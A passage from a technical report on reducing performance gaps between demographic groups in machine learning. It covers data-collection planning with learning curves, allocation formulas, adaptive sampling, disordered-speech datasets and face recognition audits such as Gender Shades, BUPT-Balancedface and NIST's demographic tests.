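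A developer could use such a set to decide which groups to examine first, but an error of 0.178 is too large for reporting how well the model performs on a group. Even the ranking may look better than it is, because the generator had trained on roughly 70% of the reference slices. The generated images did not always show the requested group. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of them but the requested age band in only 33% to 37%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five bands.

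The CompDiff study used a cleaner design, with 28,174 real X-rays that neither the generator nor the classifier had trained on. For the nine rarest combinations, the AUROC estimate from synthetic images was off by 0.023 on average, while the estimate from a real test set with 6 to 47 images per combination was off by 0.074. For the nine most common, the synthetic estimate was off by 0.038 and the estimate from the real test set by 0.010. Synthetic tests were again more accurate only where real images were very scarce, although this experiment used a single classifier.

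Both studies needed a large real reference to measure these errors. Kulynych and colleagues describe this problem as a circular dependency, in which developers generate data because they lack real examples of a group, but cannot tell whether the generated data helped without real examples. Kulynych and colleagues consider augmentation viable when a developer has hundreds of labelled examples from the target population, which can be kept for testing even if training would need thousands. They regard at least a small representative test set as essential before anyone deploys a model trained on augmented data.

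## Collecting more examples and deciding how many from each group

Recording more people from a group on which a model performs poorly can add information that repeating, altering or blending the existing examples cannot. It also costs more, so a developer needs to estimate beforehand how much new examples would help and how many should come from each group.

### Forecasting the value of new data

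A developer can make this estimate from data already in hand. Chen and colleagues did so for their census records by fitting a learning curve for each group, which relates the group's error to the number of training examples from it:

$$\text{error}_a(n_a)\approx\alpha_a\,n_a^{-\beta_a}+\delta_a.$$

Here $\alpha_a$ sets how much error more data can remove, $\beta_a$ sets how fast the error falls, and $\delta_a$ is the floor that remains with unlimited data. The floor consists of noise and whatever bias the model retains. Many kinds of model, from nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, have learning curves of roughly this shape. The procedure is to

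1. hold out at least a fifth of the data for testing;
2. train on a small random subset of the rest, then on larger and larger ones, and measure each group's test error every time;
3. repeat with new random splits (Chen and colleagues used 50) and average the results;
4. fit the three numbers for each group and extend the curves to the sizes under consideration.

The forecast applies only to new examples from the same source as the old ones.

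Suppose group A's error is $0.02+n_A^{-0.5}$ and group B's is $0.05+2\,n_B^{-0.5}$. With 9,000 examples from A and 1,000 from B, the errors are 3.1% and 11.3%. Raising B to 4,000 examples lowers its error to 8.2%. The first 1,000 new examples reduce the error by 1.9 points, but adding 1,000 more to the 4,000 would reduce it by only 0.3. Reaching 6% would require 40,000 examples from B, and no amount of data would bring B's error below 5%.

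The floor is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. In this example the developer would measure errors for B of 11.3%, 9.5% and 8.2% at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. The curve $0.579\,n^{-0.236}$, which has no floor, gives 11.3%, 9.6% and 8.2%. A test set of 1,000 people from B would be too small to distinguish the two curves, since chance alone typically moves a measured error of 9.5% by about 0.9 points. At 8,000 examples the curves still nearly agree, giving 7.2% with the floor and 6.9% without it, but at 100,000 they give 5.6% and 3.8%. A developer can therefore trust a forecast for double the present data much more than a forecast of the floor.

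When the curves flatten but a gap remains, the developer can look for the subgroup with the widest gap. In the census data, 12% of people had executive or managerial jobs. Among high earners in those jobs, the model failed to identify 41.2% of the women and 15.7% of the men. In all other jobs, it missed 54.3% of the women and 46.1% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories might help more than additional records. In the hospital notes they studied, the error rate for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so it would be sensible to start by collecting more notes or more measurements for cancer patients.

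### What a group gains from other people's examples

These curves count only the group's own examples, but a model trained on everyone also learns from the other groups. A speech recogniser, for instance, can learn much of its vocabulary from native speakers and use it on non-native ones. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for this. If $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples come from group $g$, the group's loss is about

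$$\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g.$$

- $\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}$ is the error that only the group's own examples can remove.
- $\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}$ is the error that examples from any group help to remove.
- $\delta_g$ is the floor, as before.

If the developer trains a separate model for each group, data from other groups cannot help and $\tau_g$ is zero. If the groups do not differ in any way that matters for the prediction, $\sigma_g$ is zero and it makes no difference whom the developer recruits. Most cases lie in between. Suppose that an outcome rises with certain features at the same rate in both groups but starts from a different baseline in each. Estimating a group's baseline requires data from that group, while everyone's data help to estimate the rates. Rolf and colleagues show that the error of an ordinary linear model then has one part that shrinks as $1/n_g$ and another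 that shrinks as $1/n$.

They fitted the formula to five datasets, letting the exponents differ between groups.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Examples that lower a group's loss, by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Does the thing in the photograph travel by air or land? | Animals, vehicles | The group's own |
| ISIC | Is the skin lesion malignant? | Patients aged 55 and over, younger patients | The group's own for older patients, everyone's for younger ones |
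| Goodreads | What rating accompanies the book review? | History, fantasy | Everyone's |
| Mooc | Will the student earn a certificate? | Schooling up to secondary level, beyond it | Everyone's |
| Adult | Is the person's income above $50,000? | Women, men | Everyone's |

According to the fitted exponents, quadrupling the number of animal photographs in CIFAR-4 would roughly halve the loss on animals, while quadrupling the images of older patients in ISIC would cut the loss on those patients by only about a quarter. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into individual parameters, because quite different values fit the same measurements almost equally well. The formula also assumes that examples from other groups never worsen a group's performance, but they found that leaving out the largest of the studies that make up ISIC raised the AUROC on the others from 0.890 to 0.905.

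### Why equal shares are often not the best

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose how to divide $n$ examples between the groups. Let $\gamma_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population that will use the model. Under the best division for average loss, one more example has to be worth the same wherever it comes from, or the developer could gain by swapping one person for another. If the exponent $p$ is the same for all groups, an extra example from group $g$ lowers the population's loss by about $\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2\,p\,n_g^{-p-1}$. Setting these values equal gives the best allocation,

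$$\alpha_g^*=\frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h(\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

The floors and the shared term drop out because they don't depend on how the examples are divided among groups. Equal shares are best only if $\gamma_g\sigma_g^2$ is the same for every group, and shares that match the population are usually not best either. When all groups are equally hard to learn, the formula gives a small group more than its share of the population. With $p=1$, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training data, which improves average performance across the population as well as the group's own.

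In the example with groups A and B, suppose that A makes up 90% of the population and that the developer can afford 10,000 examples. With 9,000 examples from A and 1,000 from B, one more example from B lowers the average error six times as much as one more from A. The table compares four ways to divide the 10,000 examples between the groups.

| Examples from A and B | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
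|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 1,000 (population shares) | 3.1% | 11.3% | 3.9% |
| 7,300 and 2,700 (lowest average error) | 3.2% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 (equal shares) | 3.4% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| 400 and 9,600 (lowest worst-group error) | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Equal shares give neither the lowest average error nor the lowest worst-group error, but they are a reasonable compromise here. The split in the last row eliminates the gap, but it more than doubles A's error to lower B's by 0.8 points. Few developers would accept that, which is a reason to look at the whole table instead of only the row that is best on one measure.

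Rolf and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real data by fixing the size of the training set and varying each group's share from 0% to 100%. The average loss across the population hardly changed over a wide middle range of shares, but each group's loss changed considerably. The average rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set in CIFAR-4, or older patients less than 20% in ISIC. Within the flat range, a developer can give the group with the higher loss a larger share without raising the average much.

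In the same experiments, reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group had almost no examples, and their advantage over average-loss training shrank once the mix was good. Reweighting barely changed the results on Mooc and Adult and made them worse on Goodreads. With equal group weights, 9,500 examples from group A and 500 from group B give only about the same precision as 1,900 examples split evenly, whereas 5,000 from each would give the precision of all 10,000.

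### Planning from a pilot sample

Developers can use the formula for planning only if they can estimate its parameters before collecting most of the data. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the Goodreads reviews. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the formula, and computed the split between genres that should minimise the higher of the two genres' losses. They then drew a new training set with that split, between one and eight times the size of the pilot, and trained a model on it.

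Averaged over ten repetitions, the planned division gave a lower worst-group loss than equal shares or population shares at every size, without raising the loss on the whole population. For a new set of 5,000 reviews, the plans allocated between 0.02% and 4% to one genre, far below half.

The individual plans were much less stable than their average. For a new set of 40,000, the recommended share for the same genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. Rolf and colleagues therefore advise treating the result as one signal among several, especially when the new collection will be much larger than the pilot. Developers could also collect in stages and refit the curves after each one, so that each forecast extends only a little beyond the data.

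### Gaps that remain in balanced data

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied groups that are already equal in size. They compared the accuracy gap between groups when a separate model is trained on each group with the gap when a single model is trained on all groups together. If the second gap is larger, the single model has widened the gap beyond what the difficulty of the data explains. They call this difficulty amplification.

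They first produced the effect with photographs of objects. A single network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, which was the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores, which was the hard group. The network learned the easy group faster. It eventually classified every training image in both groups correctly, but it remained less accurate on new images from the hard group, and the gap was larger than separate training on each group would predict. Over 30 such pairs of groups, joint training of a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, multiplied the gap by about 1.19.

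The factor depended on the model and was largest early in training, so stopping early, which helps reweighting, could make this problem worse. Wider networks brought it close to 1, and a penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input brought it below 1. Some simple networks also had factors below 1, but they were inaccurate on everything.

Bell and Sagun then turned to two datasets of photographs related to people:

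- FairFace contains photographs of faces with labels for age, race and gender that annotators assigned by eye. The task was to place each face in one of nine age bands. Bell and Sagun made the race groups equal in size and gave them the same mix of ages.
- Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from around the world. The task was to name the object, out of 138 kinds, and the groups were quarters of the range of household income, again equal in size.

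Both gaps remained after balancing. On FairFace the network was least accurate for faces that annotators had labelled Black, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than expected from training on each group separately. On Dollar Street the network did worse on the poorest quarter than on most others, and joint training widened the gaps there too. The FairFace evidence is stronger, because Bell and Sagun could not give the Dollar Street groups the same mix of objects. They also built the Dollar Street classifier on a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may have introduced its own gaps.

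Bell and Sagun tested remedies only on FairFace. Balancing had left some photographs of Black-labelled faces unused. Adding them gave this group about 1.6 times as many images as each of the others and narrowed its gap to every other group. In a separate run, they kept the balanced data and made each Black-labelled image twice as likely to enter a training batch. This also narrowed the gaps, but by less, even though it gave the group more weight than the extra images did, so new faces evidently helped more than repeated ones.

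### Sampling from the group that is worst off

A developer who doesn't know in advance which group is hardest can let the model's errors guide the collection. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose a simple loop. At each step, the algorithm

1. measures the current model's loss for every group on a fixed comparison set;
2. draws a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss;
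3. adjusts the model's parameters using that example.

The final model averages the parameters from all steps. Like group DRO, the method aims for the lowest possible worst-group loss, but it can spend the budget on new people instead of raising the weight of old ones. For models with a convex loss, Abernethy and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the expected worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable value by at most

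$$\frac{WL}{\sqrt{T}}+2R.$$

$W$ limits how far the parameters can move from their starting point, $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change, and $R$ limits how far a group's loss on its comparison set can differ from its true loss. Halving the first term takes four times as many steps. The second term depends on the size of the smallest comparison set, so a developer still needs a reasonable number of test examples from every group.

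Abernethy and colleagues tested the method on predicting readmission from 101,766 hospital records of people with diabetes, grouped by age. It had lower error than ordinary training on held-out records from the two oldest groups. On two smaller datasets, the worst group's loss fell during training while the losses of other groups typically rose. All of these experiments simulated data collection by drawing on stored records, so they left out the delays and refusals of real collection.

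The method works poorly when the worst group has a high irreducible error. Suppose the developer in the running example starts with 9,000 examples from A and 1,000 from B and always samples the group with the higher error. B's error never falls below 5%, and A's is already 3.1%, so the developer never samples A again. Going from 11,000 to 21,000 examples from B would lower B's error by 0.5 points. Adding 10,000 examples from A instead would lower A's error by only 0.3 points, but it would prevent more errors overall because A has nine times as many people.

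Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, found such a case in census data like that of Chen and colleagues. The task was again to predict a high income, and the groups were white men, other men, white women and other women. Adaptive collection reached a given worst-group accuracy with fewer examples than equal sampling did. But with enough data, worst-group accuracy approached 80.5% under every sampling scheme, roughly the most that this type of model can achieve on white men even when trained only on them. More records of white men no longer helped, while other groups could still have gained from more data.

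Adaptive collection did much better on a set of face photographs, where it clearly beat both equal sampling and sampling in the dataset's natural proportions. Asian people, the worst-served group, made up only 14% of those images.

Abernethy and colleagues suggest a remedy for the wasted samples: with some probability $p$, draw the next example from the whole population instead of the worst group. At $p=0.2$, about 2,000 of the next 10,000 people in the example would come from the population at large, and about 1,800 of those from A. Shekhar and colleagues instead give each group $z$ a score and sample the group with the highest one:

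$$\hat L_z+\frac{c_0}{\sqrt{N_z}}+c_1\,\text{trend}_z.$$

$\hat L_z$ is the group's measured loss and $N_z$ the number of examples collected from it so far. The middle term favours groups the developer knows little about. Without it, a group whose loss looks low by chance in a few early examples may never be sampled again, and in simulations purely greedy sampling often settled on a wrong mix. The trend term is positive while new data are raising the group's accuracy, so more of the budget goes to groups that are still improving. On artificial data with one group that could not improve, adding this term left the worst-group accuracy about the same and raised the other group's accuracy by four points.

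Shekhar and colleagues' theoretical guarantees assume that some mix of the groups equalises their losses. Abernethy and colleagues object that the conditions for this often don't hold in practice, as with the census data.

### Recording the speech that recognisers lack

Speech recognition offers evidence about both general and targeted collection. For *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands and report their age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. Their dataset, Fair-Speech, contains about 26,500 recordings and is used for testing. Participants answered broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, because people sound less natural when they read aloud.

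The researchers at Meta used it to compare two recognisers trained on social media videos, one on 29,800 hours with human transcripts and the other on over 2 million hours, mostly transcribed by larger models. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Speakers | 29,800 hours | Over 2 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Income up to $50,000 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| Income from $50,000 to $100,000 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
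| Income above $100,000 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Black or African American | 14.2 | 4.9 |
| White | 6.3 | 4.0 |

The error fell for every group, and most for Black speakers. Measured as a share of the worst group's error, as Veliche and colleagues do, the ethnicity gap narrowed from 56% to 31%, while the income gap widened from 31% to 38%. In percentage points, however, the income gap narrowed from 3.1 to 1.9. Only 41 speakers had incomes above $100,000, and after allowing for variation between speakers, the difference between the highest and lowest income bands was not statistically significant. The second recogniser was also nearly six times as large, so the extra hours cannot explain all of the improvement. Still, the comparison suggests that a large, general collection can close much of a gap without targeting specific groups.

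General collections contain little speech from people with disabilities that affect their voices. Until 2023, the largest public English dataset suitable for standardised research on such speech had 22 hours from 16 speakers. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had recordings from about 2,000 people by the end of September 2025. Researchers can use the recordings under a data agreement. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) uses a version of the project's dataset with 959 speakers who have Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

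The Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions* explain that adults record speech samples at home with a mentor's help, reading sentences and answering questions such as how they would spend a rainy day. They receive $60 after every 200 samples, up to $180 for 600, and a caregiver who helps can earn up to $90. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, which recruits people with speech problems after a stroke, gives the total time as about seven hours, so the full $180 comes to roughly $26 an hour.

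The best measurements of the effect come from a competition that used part of the recordings. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes 415 hours of recordings from 524 people, 369 of whom supplied the training data. Neither the test speakers nor the sentences in the final test appeared in the training data. Without adaptation, Whisper had a word error rate of 17.8% on this test, and the best of 22 teams reached 8.1%. The leading teams all fine-tuned public recognisers on the project's recordings. The winner also started from a recogniser other than Whisper, cut the recordings into sentences and averaged several versions of its model, so the new data account for only part of the improvement.

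People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training speech, because the project recruited only them during most of the recording period. But error fell more for people with ALS. The five best systems had an average error of 10.1% for people with Parkinson's, against 17.1% for unadapted Whisper, a reduction of 41%. For people with ALS, the average was 7.4% against 16.9%, a reduction of 56%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test varied less from one another. In terms of the scaling formula, the ALS group may have needed fewer examples of its own and may have benefited from some of what the models learned from Parkinson's speech.

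The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) announced that its recordings had helped Microsoft raise the accuracy of its Azure speech service on non-standard English by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability.

The competition's final test had too few speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for separate results, so it could not show whether these groups gained as much. They still supplied only about 4%, 6% and 2% of the data, respectively, in the later release used in *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025). In May 2026 the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) began recruiting people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing, working with the nonprofit AImpower.org and Gallaudet University. State privacy laws prevent it from enrolling residents of Illinois, Texas or Washington.

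## What more diverse training data changed in face recognition

The best-known attempts to close a performance gap with more varied training data come from companies that make face analysis software. Some products that guess a person's gender from a photograph improved within months. Researchers have found it much harder to even out errors between groups in face recognition, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person.

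People often cite evidence about gender classification as if it applied to face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that press coverage of a famous 2018 audit of gender classifiers generally failed to distinguish between the two tasks.

### Guessing gender and matching faces

A gender classifier assigns one of two labels to a photograph. Its training photographs carry the same two labels, so adding photographs of darker-skinned women, labelled as women, gives it direct examples of the task.

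A face recogniser works in a less direct way. During training, a network learns to sort photographs of thousands of people by identity. The developer then removes the last layer, and the rest of the network turns any new photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, often 512 of them. To compare two photographs with embeddings $u$ and $v$, the software computes their cosine similarity,

$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

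and declares a match if $s$ reaches a threshold $t$. A false match accepts two different people as one person, and a false non-match rejects two photographs of the same person. Raising $t$ makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

The people who use a face recognition system are normally absent from its training data, so the network has to learn what distinguishes faces in general. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 policy report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, gives the extreme example of training data that includes only one Black person. The network would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn the features that distinguish Black people from one another.

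### Gender Shades and the repeat audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of members of parliament, grouped by gender and skin type. The error rate for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, depending on the company. For lighter-skinned men it was below 1% with all three classifiers. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one benchmark then in use and 86.2% of another, which made such a gap easy to miss.

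Microsoft announced an improved classifier in June 2018. The company had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting new data on skin tone, gender and age, and changed the classifier. By its own measurements, errors fell by a factor of up to 20 for darker-skinned people and by a factor of nine for women.

An August 2018 repeat of the audit used the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the four combinations of gender and skin type.

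| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies from the first audit released new versions within seven months of receiving its results. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, fell by at most 0.3. These companies therefore narrowed the gap without making the best-served group worse off, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

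The audits do not show how much of the improvement came from the data. The Federation of American Scientists credits Microsoft's progress to balanced datasets, but Microsoft changed its classifier at the same time, and none of the companies published a comparison that separated the effects of the two changes. The audits also do not show that Amazon and Kairos had failed to improve, because nobody had tested their earlier versions on these photographs.

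The companies did not have the test photographs, but the 2018 paper gave enough information for them to assemble a similar set and tune their products to it. The scoring rule also made a large difference. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark, counting only predictions made with at least 99% confidence. The repeat audit counted every prediction and found an error rate of 17.0%.

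### Balancing men and women

Face recognisers usually make more errors on women than on men, and women are usually a minority in the training data. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) reports that women make up about 27% of MS1MV2, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women still separated matching from non-matching pairs less well for women.

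In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 networks, one for each combination of three loss functions, two photograph collections and seven training sets. Five of the seven sets had the same number of people and images but ranged from all men to all women. They measured the share of same-person pairs that each network accepted as matches at a threshold where it wrongly accepted one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

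Here are the results for the most accurate combination of data and loss function on police-style photographs, in percent.

| Training set | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 99.50 | 94.94 | 99.81 | 97.88 |
| 75% men | 99.21 | 96.51 | 99.78 | 98.58 |
| Half and half | 99.24 | 97.45 | 99.72 | 98.44 |
| 75% women | 98.59 | 97.57 | 99.43 | 98.85 |
| All women | 90.91 | 97.71 | 94.79 | 98.35 |

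The balanced set did not equalise results for men and women. A set with 75% women came closest on all four test collections. According to the paper's abstract, a mostly male set minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusions show the opposite. Among white people, the gap narrowed mostly because men's results fell by 0.65 points, while women's rose by 0.12. Black women's results rose by 0.41 points and Black men's fell by 0.29.

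More training data from women did not always improve accuracy for women. Training only on women gave the best accuracy for women in 6 of the 24 comparisons, whereas training only on men gave the best accuracy for men in 20. The network evidently learned something from men's faces that helped it recognize women's.

Albiero and colleagues also subsampled the full collections, discarding men to balance them. With the simplest loss function, this raised accuracy for both sexes in all eight comparisons. With the best loss function, it usually lowered accuracy for both. On photographs and video frames of celebrities from the web, for example, discarding more than 37,000 men from MS1MV2 cut the women's score from 25.7% to 22.3%. Subsampling can therefore discard data that a good training method would have used, even if it helps a weaker one.

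### Hair and the visible face

Some of the gap between men and women comes from the photographs used to test the systems. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* summarises experiments in which software marked the face in each picture. In the police-style photographs, the face filled 25% to 45% of most women's pictures and 45% to 70% of most men's, largely because women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face.

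The researchers then masked the edges of the images and paired each woman's image with a man's image that showed nearly the same area of the face. With no change to the network, which had been trained on mostly male data, women's false non-match rate became equal to or slightly better than men's for both Black and white people. Women's false match rate stayed higher than men's.

The same review describes tests of other explanations. Matching men's and women's pictures for facial proportions made no visible difference to the gap. In a separate test on Black men, raters found almost the same distribution of skin tones in the pairs most likely to cause a false match as in ordinary pairs. This suggests that darker skin does not by itself cause false matches, but the photographs came from a controlled setting, so the test cannot rule out effects of poor lighting.

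### Mixes of four racial groups

Researchers built the BUPT-Balancedface dataset to remove racial imbalance. It contains over a million images of 28,000 people, with 7,000 people in each of four categories labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The categories are crude, but they allow controlled comparisons.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues drew 89 training sets from it. Every set had 5,000 people with 18 images each, and only the racial mix changed. They tested the networks on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a set of deliberately difficult pairs of photographs with the same four categories, and measured bias as the variance in accuracy across the four categories.

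| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |

The skewed set gave the same mean accuracy with less variance between groups. The variance fell mainly because accuracy rose by 1.3 points on African faces and fell by 1.4 points on Caucasian faces, while accuracy for the worst-served group hardly changed.

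The advantage of that particular mix is also uncertain. Of the 22 mixes closest to balance, 21 had a smaller variance than the balanced one, including a mix with 30% Caucasian faces. It is unlikely that results would become fairer whichever group got extra data, so the balanced run's variance was probably somewhat high by chance. The variance also differed a lot between neighbouring mixes, at 10.4 with 27% African faces, 12.2 with 28% and 8.2 with 30%. The experiment supports the claim that equal shares are not automatically the fairest, in line with the theory of allocation, but it doesn't identify a better mix.

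Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways to enlarge a training set that had 2,500 people per group and ten images of each person. They added 12,500 images of one group, either five more of each existing person or ten each of 1,250 new people. With one exception, extra images of the same people raised accuracy more than images of new people did. Ten images may show a recogniser too little of how one face varies with age, angle and light. The result may not hold for sets that already have many images per person.

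### Equal counts and unequal photographs

Gwilliam and colleagues trained networks on one group at a time, with the same number of people in each training set. The network trained only on Asian faces reached 71.8% on Asian test faces, lower than the networks trained only on African faces (75.0%) or only on Caucasian faces (76.4%).

Part of the reason may be the size of the faces. Asian and Indian faces in BUPT often fill much more of the picture than African and Caucasian faces, and more than any group's faces in the test set, so the network's training images of these groups differ from the images it is tested on. BUPT also has fewer images of Indian people (about 275,000) than of Caucasian people (about 326,000), although it includes the same number of people from both groups.

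Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, also measured image quality, using software that scores how useful a photograph is for recognition. The Asian training images had the lowest mean score (66.6) and the African ones the highest (71.6). They point out that the software may itself be biased, but the scores are another sign that equal counts do not make the data equivalent across groups.

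Face size does not explain everything. Gwilliam and colleagues found that a training set split evenly between African and Caucasian faces was not the fairest, although it should have been if face size were the only factor.

Kolla and Savadamuthu trained 16 networks, including one on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four BUPT groups. Leaving a group out of the training data always lowered accuracy on that group, but by very different amounts. Accuracy on African faces fell from 94.9% to 83.1% when they were left out, while accuracy on Caucasian faces fell only from 97.0% to 92.1% when they were left out.

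Their last network was trained on MS1MV3, a collection of about five million images that is 76.3% Caucasian and only 2.6% Indian. It was more accurate than the balanced BUPT network for every group, and the standard deviation of the four accuracies was about the same (1.16 and 1.13). MS1MV3 contains roughly 130,000 Indian images, fewer than half as many as BUPT, yet accuracy on Indian faces rose from 95.5% to 97.3%. The additional images of other groups evidently made up for the shortage of Indian ones. Training on a balanced set can therefore give lower accuracy for every group than training on a large, unbalanced one. Results from speech recognisers trained on millions of hours of general speech would also suggest this.

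### Adding one group at a time

Companies that respond to an audit usually add to the data they already have. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, imitated this by starting with a training set of people from a single racial group and adding people from one chosen group in steps, retraining the network each time. They repeated this for three datasets and three types of network, and measured each group's AUROC, here the probability that two images of the same person score higher than two images of different people.

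Four results held for all the datasets and networks:

- Adding people from any group improved the results for every group, so the original group lost nothing.
- Adding people from the group with the lowest AUROC helped that group significantly more than adding anyone else.
- Adding people from the best-served group widened the gap, even when the original training set contained nobody from that group.
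- The benefit of a group's own data over other people's shrank as the training set grew.

The experiment supports collecting data from whichever group has the highest error, which need not be the group with the least data. In BUPT, for instance, networks trained without Asian or Indian faces improved more on those faces when Hong and colleagues added African or Caucasian people than when they added people from the missing group. This pattern persisted after they controlled for face size. In another dataset, however, each group gained most from its own data.

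These experiments began with training sets that left out some groups entirely, which is an extreme form of under-representation. The largest dataset had 5,000 people per group, so the results may not apply to companies with far larger datasets. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, but an airport gate or a police search uses only one.

### Why a single threshold matters

Developers set the threshold of a face recogniser very high to make false matches rare, so the false match rate depends on the upper tail of the distribution of similarity scores between different people. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve in group A and the threshold lies four standard deviations above the mean. About one pair in 32,000 is then a false match. If group B's scores have the same spread but a mean 0.8 standard deviations higher, its false match rate is about 22 times as high. If the means are equal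 but B's scores are spread 10% more widely, its rate is more than four times as high. Small differences in the score distributions can therefore produce large ratios between false match rates, and balancing the training data may leave a large gap even if it evens out the means.

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that researchers have often missed this because they report each group's accuracy at the threshold that suits that group best. Kolla and Savadamuthu's accuracies are of this type. Linghu and colleagues instead use one threshold for everybody, as an international standard recommends, and measure how unequal the false match rates $F_1,\dots,F_D$ of the $D$ groups are:

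$$\text{inequality}=\frac{D}{D-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|F_i-F_j|}{2D^2\,\bar F},$$

where $\bar F$ is their mean. The result, a version of the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes, is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if a single group suffers every false match. The same formula works for false non-matches.

Whether a change appears to reduce the gap between groups can depend on the measure. When Linghu and colleagues doubled the depth of a network trained on balanced data, the spread of the per-group accuracies fell from 0.93 to 0.67, but the inequality of false matches on the same test rose from 0.64 to 0.88.

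They also trained the same network on the balanced BUPT set and on a larger, unbalanced related set. They tested both versions on RFW and on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which is balanced by gender as well as race.

| Test and training set | Same-person pairs accepted | Inequality of false matches | Inequality of false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, balanced | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| RFW, larger and unbalanced | 78.5% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
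| BFW, balanced | 76.6% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| BFW, larger and unbalanced | 74.9% | 0.82 | 0.13 |

On BFW, the balanced set nearly halved the inequality of false matches. On RFW, it made no difference to false matches and doubled the inequality of false non-matches. The unbalanced set was also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

Linghu and colleagues' own remedy acts on the tail directly. In every training batch, it pushes each face's embedding away from those of the ten most similar faces of other people in the same group. With the balanced data and the deeper network, this lowered the inequality of false matches from 0.88 to 0.64 on RFW and from 0.64 to 0.34 on BFW. The method needs group labels only during training, whereas setting a separate threshold for each group requires them in use.

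### False matches in leading systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the largest body of evidence on commercial products. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, companies submit their algorithms, and NIST sets one threshold for each so that 0.003% of comparisons overall are false matches. It then computes the false match rate for each region of birth, sex and age group, comparing only people who share all three. The photographs are high-quality frontal portraits.

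The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's results of March 2025. Averaged over the ten leading systems, false matches were

- about 23 times as frequent for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe;
- about 4.6 times as frequent for women as for men;
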